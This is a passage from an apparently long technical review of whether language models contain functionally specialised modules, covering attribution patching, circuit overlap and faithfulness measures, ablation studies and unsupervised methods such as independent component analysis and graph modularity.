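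The contrasts may be at fault. The hard sums in the original study used numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones numbers from 1 to 20, so a unit that merely responds to three-digit numbers would be classified as a reasoning unit. Like the predictivity scores for T5, a localizer measures how units respond, not whether their responses affect the model's answer.

### Attribution patching on one subtraction

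Han and colleagues instead ranked feed-forward neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Their method, attribution patching, needs minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem with a small difference that changes the correct answer. One pair is "132 - 129 =" (answer 3) and "130 - 129 =" (answer 1).

The model first runs on both versions, and the experimenter records every neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The next step is to measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. Let $L$ be the logit of "3" minus the logit of "1", where a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The gradient $\partial L/\partial z_i$ gives the rate at which this preference changes as the activation $z_i$ of neuron $i$ changes. The neuron's attribution is

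$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for 132 and 0.5 for 130, and the gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is $(2.0 - 0.5) \times 0.4 = 0.6$. If the experimenter replaced the 2.0 with 0.5 while the model worked on the first problem, the preference for "3" should fall by about 0.6.

Actually making that replacement would take one run per neuron, and the largest of the six models has about 2.5 million neurons. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them at once. But the method assumes that $L$ changes at a constant rate between the two activations, which is only roughly true, so the top neurons still need a direct test.

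A neuron scores well only if both factors are large. One that distinguishes 132 from 130 but has no influence on the answer has a gradient near zero, so it scores low. A neuron that registers the minus sign may be essential to the calculation, but it scores zero if its activation is the same in both versions. The method therefore finds neurons that affect the answer and respond differently to the two problems, but it can miss neurons that are necessary for solving both.

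For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs, often around a thousand, and kept the 0.1% of the model's neurons with the highest positive totals.

### Results in the four domains

The 46 tasks cover four domains, each matched to one of the brain networks. The 20 formal tasks include arithmetic in digits and in words, logic, and predicting the output of short programs. The 8 language tasks mostly concern grammar. The 9 physical tasks involve questions such as whether an object floats or sinks, and the 9 social tasks cover people's feelings, beliefs, roles and moral conduct. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Han and colleagues kept only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time.

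They then used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the top neurons for each pair of tasks. For the ablations, they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model worked on a different task. The replacement values came from the alternative version of the problem being tested. The table gives the average overlap and the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains |
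|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

In all six models, overlap within domains is 3.5 to 5.9 times the overlap across domains. The overall averages somewhat overstate the pattern because the formal domain's 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. If the four domains had equal weight, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9, and the average overlap would be about 11% instead of 12.9%.

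The social result is much weaker than the formal one. Ablating neurons from one social task lowered scores on other social tasks by 7.9 points, a quarter of the formal loss, and the difference from the loss in other domains was not statistically significant. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the neurons' values with averages lowered scores on other tasks in the same domain by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, but only 1.9 for social and 1.8 for physical reasoning. Most of the social and physical effect in that model therefore depends on inserting values that support the wrong answer.

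Han and colleagues also tested whether the overlaps alone would reveal the domains. They linked each task to the five tasks it overlapped with most, then used a clustering program to divide the tasks into four groups based on these links. The groups mostly matched the intended domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. This index measures how well two groupings agree about which pairs of tasks belong together, and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

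### Sharing between domains

The 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times what we would expect if neurons were picked uniformly at random, and the concentration of important neurons in certain layers can't explain the excess. For random sets to overlap by 3.0%, all the important neurons would have to lie within less than 2% of the network, or about one layer of a 60-layer model. Some sharing between domains is therefore real, and it may come from neurons that help choose an answer in any task, or from neurons with such large output weights that they rank high in almost every domain.

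Most of this sharing is among the three kinds of reasoning. The averages in the table imply that two tasks from different reasoning domains share about 4.4% of their neurons. If language overlaps about equally with the other three domains, physical and social tasks share around 6% with each other. Social tasks share only 8.6% among themselves, so the division between social and physical reasoning looks weak compared with the one between language and reasoning.

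The groups also have no sharp boundaries. The most important neurons for a task are quite specific to its domain, but lower-ranked neurons contribute to more and more tasks outside it. In Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons lowered performance by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points outside it. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points.

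In one example of free writing, which uses the larger cutoff, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat affects a rubber band. When they set the language neurons to zero, the model's answer was physically correct but contained grammatical errors. When they set the physical neurons to zero, the answer was grammatical but physically wrong. This illustrates a double dissociation, although it comes from one question.

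### How a model can lose language neurons and still reason

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that ablating language units left their models unable to do anything, while Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The first study removed units that distinguish sentences from invented words, and these may take part in reading any text. The second used attribution patching on pairs such as "The actresses stand" and "The actress stands", which selects neurons that carry the difference between singular and plural. A model can process an arithmetic problem without tracking that difference.

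The replacement values make the separation look even cleaner, because they partly account for the small loss in other domains. When Han and colleagues ablated language neurons during "132 - 129 =", they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from "130 - 129 =". A neuron that helps the model read the minus sign would get nearly the same value in both, so ablating it would have almost no effect even if the model needed it.

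Zeroing avoids the problem, and the separation remains. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing the language neurons lowered performance by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points in other domains. Zeroing the formal neurons lowered it by 6.2 points on other formal tasks and, again, only 0.7 points elsewhere. These drops are smaller than the headline figures, but they are better evidence of a double dissociation.

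"Language" may still be too broad a name for the first set of neurons. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject or "these" to a plural noun, and a sixth requires the singular or plural of an invented word. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. In each of seven models, they found the 1% of residual-stream units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical examples of each of 67 English constructions.

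Constructions that test agreement between a determiner and its noun shared 69% of their units on average, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other constructions. In some categories, including quantifiers and irregular forms, even constructions within the same category shared few units. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 constructions.

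Randomly relabelling grammatical sentences produced an overlap of only 1%, so units with unusually large activations don't explain the agreement result. That result suggests that Han and colleagues would have found less overlap within language if they had used a broader choice of grammar tasks. Hanna and colleagues also found little overlap between the circuits for different grammar tasks.

### Prompt formats and answer types

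Tasks in the same domain often share features unrelated to the reasoning they require. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format, two worked examples followed by a third case, and the answer is one of two labels, such as "floats" or "sinks". Many social tasks end in a word for an emotion, and all nine arithmetic tasks end in a number. Because Han and colleagues measured attributions at the last token before the answer, their method could favour neurons that select a type of answer over neurons that compute the answer itself.

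The answers to the formal tasks include digits, number words, "Yes" and "No", logical formulas and the names of fruit, yet the clustering still recovered most of the domain. This is evidence against answer type as a complete explanation. But the average overlap can hide large differences between pairs of tasks. Arithmetic pairs make up about a fifth of those in the formal domain. If they shared 40% of their neurons and all other formal pairs shared 8%, the average would be about 14%, close to the real figure.

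Prompt format could also make two domains look less separate than they are. Three of the nine social tasks use two worked examples as well, which may explain part of the overlap between social and physical reasoning. A direct test would give tasks from all four domains the same format and possible answers, for instance by asking every question as a choice between A and B. If the groups remained, format and answer type couldn't explain them.

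Some of the minimal pairs may also select neurons that have more to do with choosing between two options than with logic or physics. In three of the four logic tasks, the alternative version only changes "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". The model has to infer W from "U or W" and "not U" in both versions. Neurons that perform the inference may therefore have nearly the same activation in both and drop out of the ranking, leaving those that respond to the change in the question. Two of the physical tasks similarly change "easier" to "harder" or "top" to "bottom".

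Another measure of importance might also select different neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search of 17 models for parts specific to Chinese or English. A full double dissociation between the two languages appeared in only 5 models, and which language looked separate depended on the measure. Han and colleagues varied the cutoff and the method of ablation, but always ranked neurons by attribution patching.

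### GPT-2 and similar wording

Han and colleagues ran two checks on whether the groups come from the datasets rather than from the models' reasoning. In the first, they applied the same procedure to GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both versions correctly for 77% of language problems, but for only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social problems. Its scores on those three types were below the 25% expected from random choices because it usually chose the same answer for both versions.

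In GPT-2, overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation among kinds of reasoning depends on the model's ability to solve the tasks. They describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. This overstates the gap, since their standardized effect size is 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models.

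This check makes it unlikely that the datasets and procedure would produce the full pattern in any model, but the pattern could still reflect the type of answer rather than the type of reasoning. A neuron that promotes "floats" over "sinks" can have a high attribution only if the model's preference changes between the two versions of a problem. GPT-2's preference rarely changed, so its results would miss both neurons that merely select the answer and neurons involved in reasoning about buoyancy.

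The second check compared the wording and meaning of the prompts. Han and colleagues measured the similarity between tasks in four ways, ranging from shared vocabulary to SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a vector. When they clustered the tasks by each of the four measures, the SBERT clusters matched the four domains most closely. Their adjusted Rand index was 0.39, about half the score for clusters based on neuron overlap.

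They also tested whether two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than their similarity in meaning would predict. Such tasks did under all four measures of similarity, by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with the three simpler measures but only 0.14 with SBERT. Much of the apparent effect of domain therefore goes together with similarity in meaning. All four measures cover only the prompts, so they don't control for similar answers.

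### The comparison with the brain

Han and colleagues chose the four domains before looking at the models, so they couldn't adjust the categories to fit the results. When they shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times, the real labels fit the overlaps far better than the random ones. But splitting the formal tasks into arithmetic, logic and code might fit as well or better, and the clustering couldn't have shown this because the program had to produce exactly four groups. Tasks that mix domains, such as predicting where someone will look for a ball that has rolled away, would be a harder test than clear examples of one domain.

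Han and colleagues note that neuroscientists have not tested many of these tasks in brain scanners, so the assignment of those tasks to brain networks is a hypothesis. The description of the language network is also disputed. Hanna and colleagues report that some neuroscientists think the evidence relies too heavily on brain imaging, and others question the separation between language and its use.

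The arrangement also differs from the brain's, since the neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same layers of the models. Only the language neurons have a substantial presence in the early layers. The models therefore resemble the brain in which tasks share components, but not in how those components are arranged.

Han and colleagues compare the result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop the same trait because they face the same problem. Using fewer neurons saves energy in a brain, but nothing in a model's training rewards it for keeping neurons inactive. They argue persuasively that if models develop specialized neurons anyway, saving energy can't be necessary for specialization. They suggest that separation instead keeps different computations from interfering with one another, but they did not test this.

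The analogy with evolution is weaker because bats and whales developed echolocation independently, while language models learn from text that people wrote. People write about feelings and about falling objects in different words and settings, and a model could pick up this division from the text without facing the problems that shaped the brain. Training similar models on data with a different mix of topics would help to show whether the division comes from the text or from problems like those that shaped the brain.

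These results don't show when the separation arose during training. GPT-2 is a different, much smaller model, so it can't stand in for an early stage of any of the six, and all six had finished both pre-training and instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Neurons may have served one domain from the start, or general-purpose neurons may have become specialized later. The only hint is that AlKhamissi and colleagues found the localizer's language units in much the same layers before and after instruction tuning. Pre-training therefore probably determines where those units are, but only checkpoints from training could show when they became language units.

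## Circuits that several tasks share

Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for different kinds of thinking, but a list of important neurons doesn't show how they connect or whether they are enough to do the task. To study both, researchers look for a circuit, the smallest set of components and connections they can find that reproduces a model's behaviour on one task. They test it by disabling everything else. Modules look much less separate when researchers compare circuits, though the amount of overlap they find depends heavily on which units they count.

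### Grammar tasks with little in common

Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five formal tasks, which test the form of language, and five functional tasks, which test what a speaker does with it. The formal tasks include matching a verb to its subject, choosing between "never" and "ever", and forming the plural of an invented noun. The functional tasks include naming a country's capital, remembering which object is in which box, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

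The components in these circuits are attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. An edge carries the output of one component into the input of a later one. Because that input is a sum of earlier outputs, an experimenter can alter a single edge by replacing one term of the sum.

Take the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the alternative "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". To test a circuit $C$, the experimenter runs the model on the first prompt, but lets only the circuit's edges carry activations from that run. All other edges carry activations from the alternative prompt, so component $v$ receives

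$$\text{input}(v)=\sum_{(u,v)\in C} z_u+\sum_{(u,v)\notin C} z'_u$$

where $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the alternative. If the circuit lacks an edge that carries the plural, the singular gets through and the model shifts towards "is". Faithfulness measures how much of the model's original preference survives:

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\emptyset}{m-m_\emptyset}$$

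Here $m$ is the full model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, $m_C$ is the preference with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is the preference when every edge carries the alternative. If these are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8, the faithfulness is 1.4/1.6, or 0.875.

Hanna and colleagues ranked the edges with a refined form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They then kept the fewest top-ranked edges that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. On average, the circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the one for recalling the colours of objects contained 3.00%.

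The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. The formal tasks have only slightly more in common with one another than with the rest, which is evidence against a single grammar module. The highest index, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. Three tasks that involve tracking people or objects averaged 0.27.

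These figures are low but far above chance. Two random circuits containing 0.71% and 3.00% of the edges would have an index of about 0.006. The difference in size also limits the index, which would be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward layers, and most of the edges common to all circuits connected two feed-forward layers. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part a backbone and consider it the main source of overlap. But excluding it from every circuit lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10, so much of the overlap must come from other parts of the circuits.

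### Running one circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether the circuit for one task can perform another. The experimenter runs the model on prompts from task B, keeps the edges in task A's circuit, and replaces the activations on all other edges with those from task B's alternative prompts. The score is $F$, calculated for task B.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
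|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by cross-task faithfulness, all five formal tasks formed their own group, whereas grouping by overlap had mixed formal and functional tasks. The separation became clearer when they built the circuits from whole components, or from individual numbers in the components' outputs, instead of edges.

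Overlap gives every edge the same weight, while faithfulness depends on how much each edge contributes. Suppose a task's circuit has 100 edges, but the task depends mainly on a chain of four, all of them necessary, and the other 96 have small effects. A second circuit of 100 edges could share 97 edges with the first but lack one of the four in the chain. The overlap would be 97/103, or 0.94, but the cross-task faithfulness would be close to zero. A different circuit of 100 edges might share only the four in the chain. Its overlap would be 4/196, or 0.02, yet it could do most of the task.

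The evidence for a formal group is still modest. A formal circuit typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task (median 0.11), compared with at least 85% on its own task. A circuit can also score well on another task because it leaves out components that push towards wrong answers, even if the two tasks work differently. The results fit better with grammar tasks sharing a few influential connections than with one module handling all of grammar.

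### Circuits for editing strings

It is hard to predict how much circuitry verb agreement and choosing between "never" and "ever" should share. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, avoided this problem by using tasks with known relationships. They trained a small Transformer, with about 58 million parameters, on ten ways of editing strings of symbols. Given A B C D, for example, *copy* returns A B C D, *echo* returns A B C D D, *repeat* returns the string twice, *reverse* returns D C B A, *swap* exchanges the first and last symbols, and *shift* moves the first symbol to the end.

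For each task, they trained a mask over the individual output activations of the attention and feed-forward components. The training rewarded masks that reproduced the full model's output and penalized those that kept many activations. They replaced activations outside the mask with their average values. The resulting circuits ranged from 13% of the activations for *copy* to 39% for *prepend*, which puts the second of two strings before the first.

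Overlap again poorly predicted which tasks a circuit could solve. The circuits for *reverse* and *swap* had an overlap index of 0.42, compared with about 0.09 for random sets of the same size, but the *reverse* circuit solved only 1% of *swap* problems, and the *swap* circuit solved 27% of *reverse* problems. The highest index, 0.46, was between *prepend* and *append*, which joins two strings in their original order. The *prepend* circuit solved 64% of *append* problems, while the *append* circuit solved no *prepend* problems. An overlap index is the same in both directions, so it can't show this asymmetry.

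Cross-task faithfulness can also overstate how much of a circuit two tasks share. Mondorf and colleagues defined it as the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, with 1 for identical outputs. The *copy* circuit scored 0.64 on *swap*, but the two tasks have the same correct output except at the first and last symbols. At the positions where the correct outputs differ, the circuit scored 0.01.

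Although the *repeat* circuit solved 90% of *copy* problems and the *echo* circuit 83%, only 42% to 57% of the *copy* circuit lies in any one of the other circuits. That overlap is greater than chance, but it doesn't clearly support Mondorf and colleagues' description of the *copy* circuit as largely embedded in the others.

They also combined circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either of two masks. The *repeat* circuit solved 6% of *echo* problems and the *reverse* circuit none, but together they solved 78%. The *swap* and *reverse* circuits together solved 33% of *shift* problems, compared with 7% and 0% separately. But adding the *repeat* circuit to the *reverse* circuit cut accuracy on *reverse* from 96% to 10%.

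Mondorf and colleagues take the new abilities as a sign of some modularity, in the sense of parts that can be recombined. A simpler possible explanation is that the combined circuit keeps more activations and is therefore closer to the full model, which solves all of these tasks. Judging by their sizes and overlap, the *repeat* and *reverse* circuits together keep about 28% of the activations, nearly twice as many as the *echo* circuit. Adding randomly chosen activations to the *repeat* circuit, in the same number as the *reverse* circuit adds, would show whether the *reverse* circuit contributes anything particular. The loss of accuracy on *reverse* shows that the two circuits interfere, so they are not independent parts.

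### Consistent circuits that are not specific

A task's circuit is usually an average over many examples, so its parts may matter for only some of them. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. A circuit is consistent if the same units matter across examples of the task. Sun describes a similar property, circuit stability, in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. A circuit is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

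They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. These were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, working out which of two people received an object, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples $i$ of a task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution, which gives a set $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of these sets. Consistency is then the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit:

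$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy lost on task A when the experimenter sets the circuit for task B to zero. The specificity gap for A is $\Delta_A^A$ minus the average of $\Delta_A^B$ over the other five tasks. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points.

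Li and Subramani used two attribution methods: EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues also used, and RelP, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one.

| Units | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Feed-forward neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

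Circuits made of whole components are consistent but barely specific, and the reverse is true of circuits made of neurons. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

Much of the overlap in whole components comes from the feed-forward layers. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 feed-forward layers, so the top 10% is 24 components. With EAP-IG, between 20 and 24 of these were feed-forward layers, depending on the task. Two random sets of 24 of the 26 feed-forward layers would have an overlap index of about 0.86, and Li and Subramani measured 0.83 and 0.88 in the two Gemma models. We can therefore conclude from the overlap that feed-forward layers outrank heads, but very little about whether the tasks are related.

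The ablation has the same problem. Setting either of two such circuits to zero removes most of the feed-forward layers, which is likely to disrupt most of the model's abilities. In Qwen3 4B, the average example's circuit included 30 to 35 of the model's 36 feed-forward layers. RelP selected many more heads in the Gemma models, where the specificity gap rose to about 13 points. But the gap stayed near zero in the Llama and Qwen models, so the feed-forward layers can't be the whole explanation.

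A better test removes only the components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. For addition, this reduced accuracy by 95% on the task itself and by 25% on the others. For the other five tasks, it harmed unrelated tasks at least about as much as the target task. Li and Subramani suggest that some of these components may be noise from the attribution method. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less, with an average index of 0.23, than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, which had an average of 0.56.

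These findings weaken the inference, common in earlier studies, that two tasks use the same algorithm if they share components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), for example, found that the circuit GPT-2 Medium uses to identify who received an object shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani point out that every task might need the shared components, and only a comparison with unrelated tasks can rule that out.

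### Ten shared heads, two computations

A model can use all the same heads for two tasks and still perform different computations, because it can connect the heads differently. For example, a model that receives five symbols might have ten heads for handling them. The early heads $a_1$ to $a_5$ each read one input symbol, and the late heads $b_1$ to $b_5$ each write one output symbol. To copy the string, each late head takes its symbol from the early head with the same number. To shift the string by one place, $b_1$ takes its symbol from $a_2$, $b_2$ from $a_3$, and so on, with $b_5$ taking its symbol from $a_1$.

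| | Copy | Shift | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $a_1$–$a_5$, $b_1$–$b_5$ | $a_1$–$a_5$, $b_1$–$b_5$ | 10/10 = 1 |
| Edges | $a_1{\to}b_1$, $a_2{\to}b_2$, $a_3{\to}b_3$, $a_4{\to}b_4$, $a_5{\to}b_5$ | $a_2{\to}b_1$, $a_3{\to}b_2$, $a_4{\to}b_3$, $a_5{\to}b_4$, $a_1{\to}b_5$ | 0/10 = 0 |
| Output for A B C D E | A B C D E | B C D E A | no position matches |

Deleting any one head spoils one output symbol in both tasks, so the specificity gap is zero. Cross-task faithfulness measured on whole heads is 1 because keeping all ten heads preserves both tasks. Only a test on edges shows the difference. If the experimenter keeps the five edges for copying and runs the shift task, every late head receives its symbol from the alternative prompt, and faithfulness is zero.

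A real model can switch connections in this way without changing its weights, because a head uses the input to compute where to attend. The instruction "copy" or "shift" can therefore change which symbol each late head receives.

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) looked for such changes in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts state which arrows exist between three points, for instance that A→B and B→C are present and A→C is absent. In one task, the model must say whether there is a path from A through B to C, and in another, whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. Both tasks use the same facts, but in this example the right answer is yes for the first and no for the second.

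To measure the influence of head $i$ on a later component $j$, they shifted the head's output by a fixed amount $\delta$ in each direction and recorded the resulting values $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ at $j$:

$$I_{ij}=\frac{z_j^+-z_j^-}{2\delta}$$

Changing the question changed these influences. In the smallest model, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled, from 0.011 to 0.024, while its influence on another went from −0.015 to almost zero.

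In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also changed the task without changing the prompt. They computed the average difference in activations between prompts asking about fact 2 and prompts asking about fact 1. At an early layer, they added this difference for prompts asking about fact 1 and subtracted it for prompts asking about fact 2. Both models then answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, while random changes to the activations changed no answers. One of the later heads they tracked switched almost entirely from responding to fact 1 to responding to fact 2, with the share of its response due to fact 2 rising by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen.

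The head may do a single job in both cases, passing on whichever fact the question asks about, just as a calculator's addition routine does the same thing with different numbers. Restoring the head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so its own contribution was small.

Mohapatra and Bassett also tested the connection between two heads more directly. For each prompt, they estimated how changes in the earlier head's output affect the later head, with and without the edit. They used these estimates to predict the later head's response to a separate, measured change in the earlier one. Compared with the average of the two estimates, the estimate for the matching condition lowered the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. The connection therefore changed considerably with the task in Gemma but only slightly in Qwen.

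### Does the size of the unit explain the sharing?

A large unit can look shared because it contains many small ones. Suppose two unrelated tasks each depend on a random 0.1% of the numbers a model computes, and we count a component as important to a task if it contains at least one of that task's numbers. A feed-forward layer with 8,000 neurons has only about a 0.03% chance ($0.999^{8000}$) of containing none, so the two tasks would share nearly every feed-forward layer. A head that outputs 128 numbers has only a 12% chance of containing at least one, so the expected index for heads is about 0.06. For single neurons, it is 0.0005.

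Llama-3.2-3B roughly fits this pattern. Heads made up more than half of each of its six EAP-IG circuits. But of the 17 components that Li and Subramani found in all six, 14 were feed-forward layers and three were heads. One of those heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. The size of the feed-forward layers can explain much of why circuits share them, whereas the three heads seem to perform general operations that many tasks need.

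Small units, by contrast, can look separate for reasons unrelated to the task. A neuron that matters for a few particular sums is unlikely to matter for a science question, but it may be just as irrelevant to most other sums. The median reuse of about 4% suggests that many important neurons are this specific.

Polysemantic neurons don't seem to be the cause. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe each of a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. These features are supposed to have clearer functions than neurons. Average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, but 91% to 100% for whole components, depending on the task. The specificity gap was 28% of normal accuracy for features and 30% for neurons.

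When Gemma-2-2B had to work out who received an object, removing the features shared by at least half of the examples left its accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. If so, a search for what all examples share would find the template but miss the features that select the name.

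Such example-by-example differences can't explain all of Han and colleagues' results, because different tasks in the same domain still shared far more of their top neurons than tasks from different domains did. Li and Subramani's experiment also gives limited evidence against the worry that the shared neurons only select a type of answer. The colour questions and the science questions all have a letter as their answer, yet their neuron circuits hardly overlapped. The evidence is limited because a neuron that promotes the letter A may matter in too few examples to enter the circuit.

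To separate these explanations, researchers could combine neurons within one model into random groups of increasing size and measure overlap and specificity at each size. If random groups as large as a feed-forward layer look as widely shared as the real layers, size is enough to explain the sharing. Groups that stay specific as they grow would be better candidates for modules than whole layers or single neurons.

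## Modules found without naming their functions first

Before researchers look for modules, they choose the size of the unit and usually the functions to look for. The list of functions can shape the result. Ranking neurons by their importance for a task always produces a top 0.1%, even if the model has no separate machinery for that task. Researchers can also miss a module that cuts across the categories on their list. Suppose a model has a group of neurons for closing brackets in code, mathematics and ordinary prose. A study with one task for each kind of text would find these neurons three times and report that the tasks overlap, without identifying a separate module for brackets.

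Researchers who use unsupervised methods record a model's activity on many texts, group the components that are active together, and only then ask what each group does. They still choose the texts, which components to group, and often the number of groups.

### Independent component analysis

Neuroscientists use independent component analysis (ICA) to find networks in brain scans. It recovers separate signals from mixtures of them, as when two microphones each pick up the same two people talking at once. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied it to three language models. They treated the activity $x_i(t)$ of unit $i$ at token $t$ as a weighted sum of hidden signals $s_k(t)$:

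$$x_i(t)=\sum_k a_{ik}\,s_k(t)$$

The weight $a_{ik}$ is the strength of signal $k$ in unit $i$. Both the weights and the signals are unknown, so ICA assumes that the signals are statistically independent. A sum of independent signals usually follows a bell curve more closely than the signals themselves do. The algorithm rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then searches for the combination of units whose values look least like a bell curve, since this is probably a single signal. For each signal, Liu and colleagues kept the units with the largest weights and called them a functional network.

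Their units are the individual numbers in the output vectors of the feed-forward layers. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these numbers. They call each one a neuron, but every hidden neuron in a layer can contribute to each of that layer's output numbers. A functional network is therefore not a group of neurons as Zhang and colleagues or Han and colleagues used the term.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the networks recur by extracting ten templates from a pool of texts and comparing them with networks from individual texts. They counted a match when the Jaccard index was above 0.2. For a single kind of text, such as news or code, the most common template had up to 208 matches in GPT-2 and 73 in Qwen2.5-3B, but at most 8 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few, but they didn't test this.

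They then switched off networks. The table shows the results for GPT-2 after fine-tuning on AG News, a benchmark for sorting news articles by topic.

| Units switched off | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.1% |
| Random units | 15% of all units | 84.9% |
| Network 7 | 15 | 84.8% |
| Network 9 | 15 | 67.5% |
| Network 5 | 36 | 57.5% |
| All ten networks | under 2% of all units | 55.6% |

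Some of these small sets matter a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show what they do. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching off ten networks lowered accuracy from 84% to 0% on a test of whether film reviews are positive. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. AlKhamissi and colleagues saw a similar breakdown when they removed language units, and the same doubt about units with very large activations applies here. Random units with equally large activations would be a better control.

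The networks also overlap. The sizes of the ten in the table add up to 366 units, but fewer than 185 of those units are different. ICA extracts independent signals, and two independent signals can use the same units. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the networks with human categories of skill, or test whether a model with one network removed can still do the tasks that depend on another.

They also did the reverse experiment, keeping only the units in the networks. GPT-2 still scored 84.6% on AG News with 830 units, or 9% of the total. All of the hidden neurons can still contribute to the units that remain, so this doesn't mean that 9% of the hidden neurons are enough.

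### Graph modularity

Another approach is to draw a graph in which the nodes are components and the edges connect components that have something in common. An algorithm then looks for communities, which are groups with many edges inside them and few between them. Many algorithms try to maximize the modularity $Q$, which Béna and Goodman used to describe the wiring of their small networks:

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

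Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside community $c$, and $d_c$ is the total number of edge ends at the nodes in $c$. The first term is the share of edges inside the community, and the second is the share we would expect if we cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random.

Take six nodes that form two triangles, with one edge joining the triangles. There are seven edges. Each triangle has three edges inside it and seven edge ends, two at each of its ordinary nodes and three at the node with the bridge. If each triangle is a community,

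$$Q=2\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right]=\frac{6}{7}-\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.36$$

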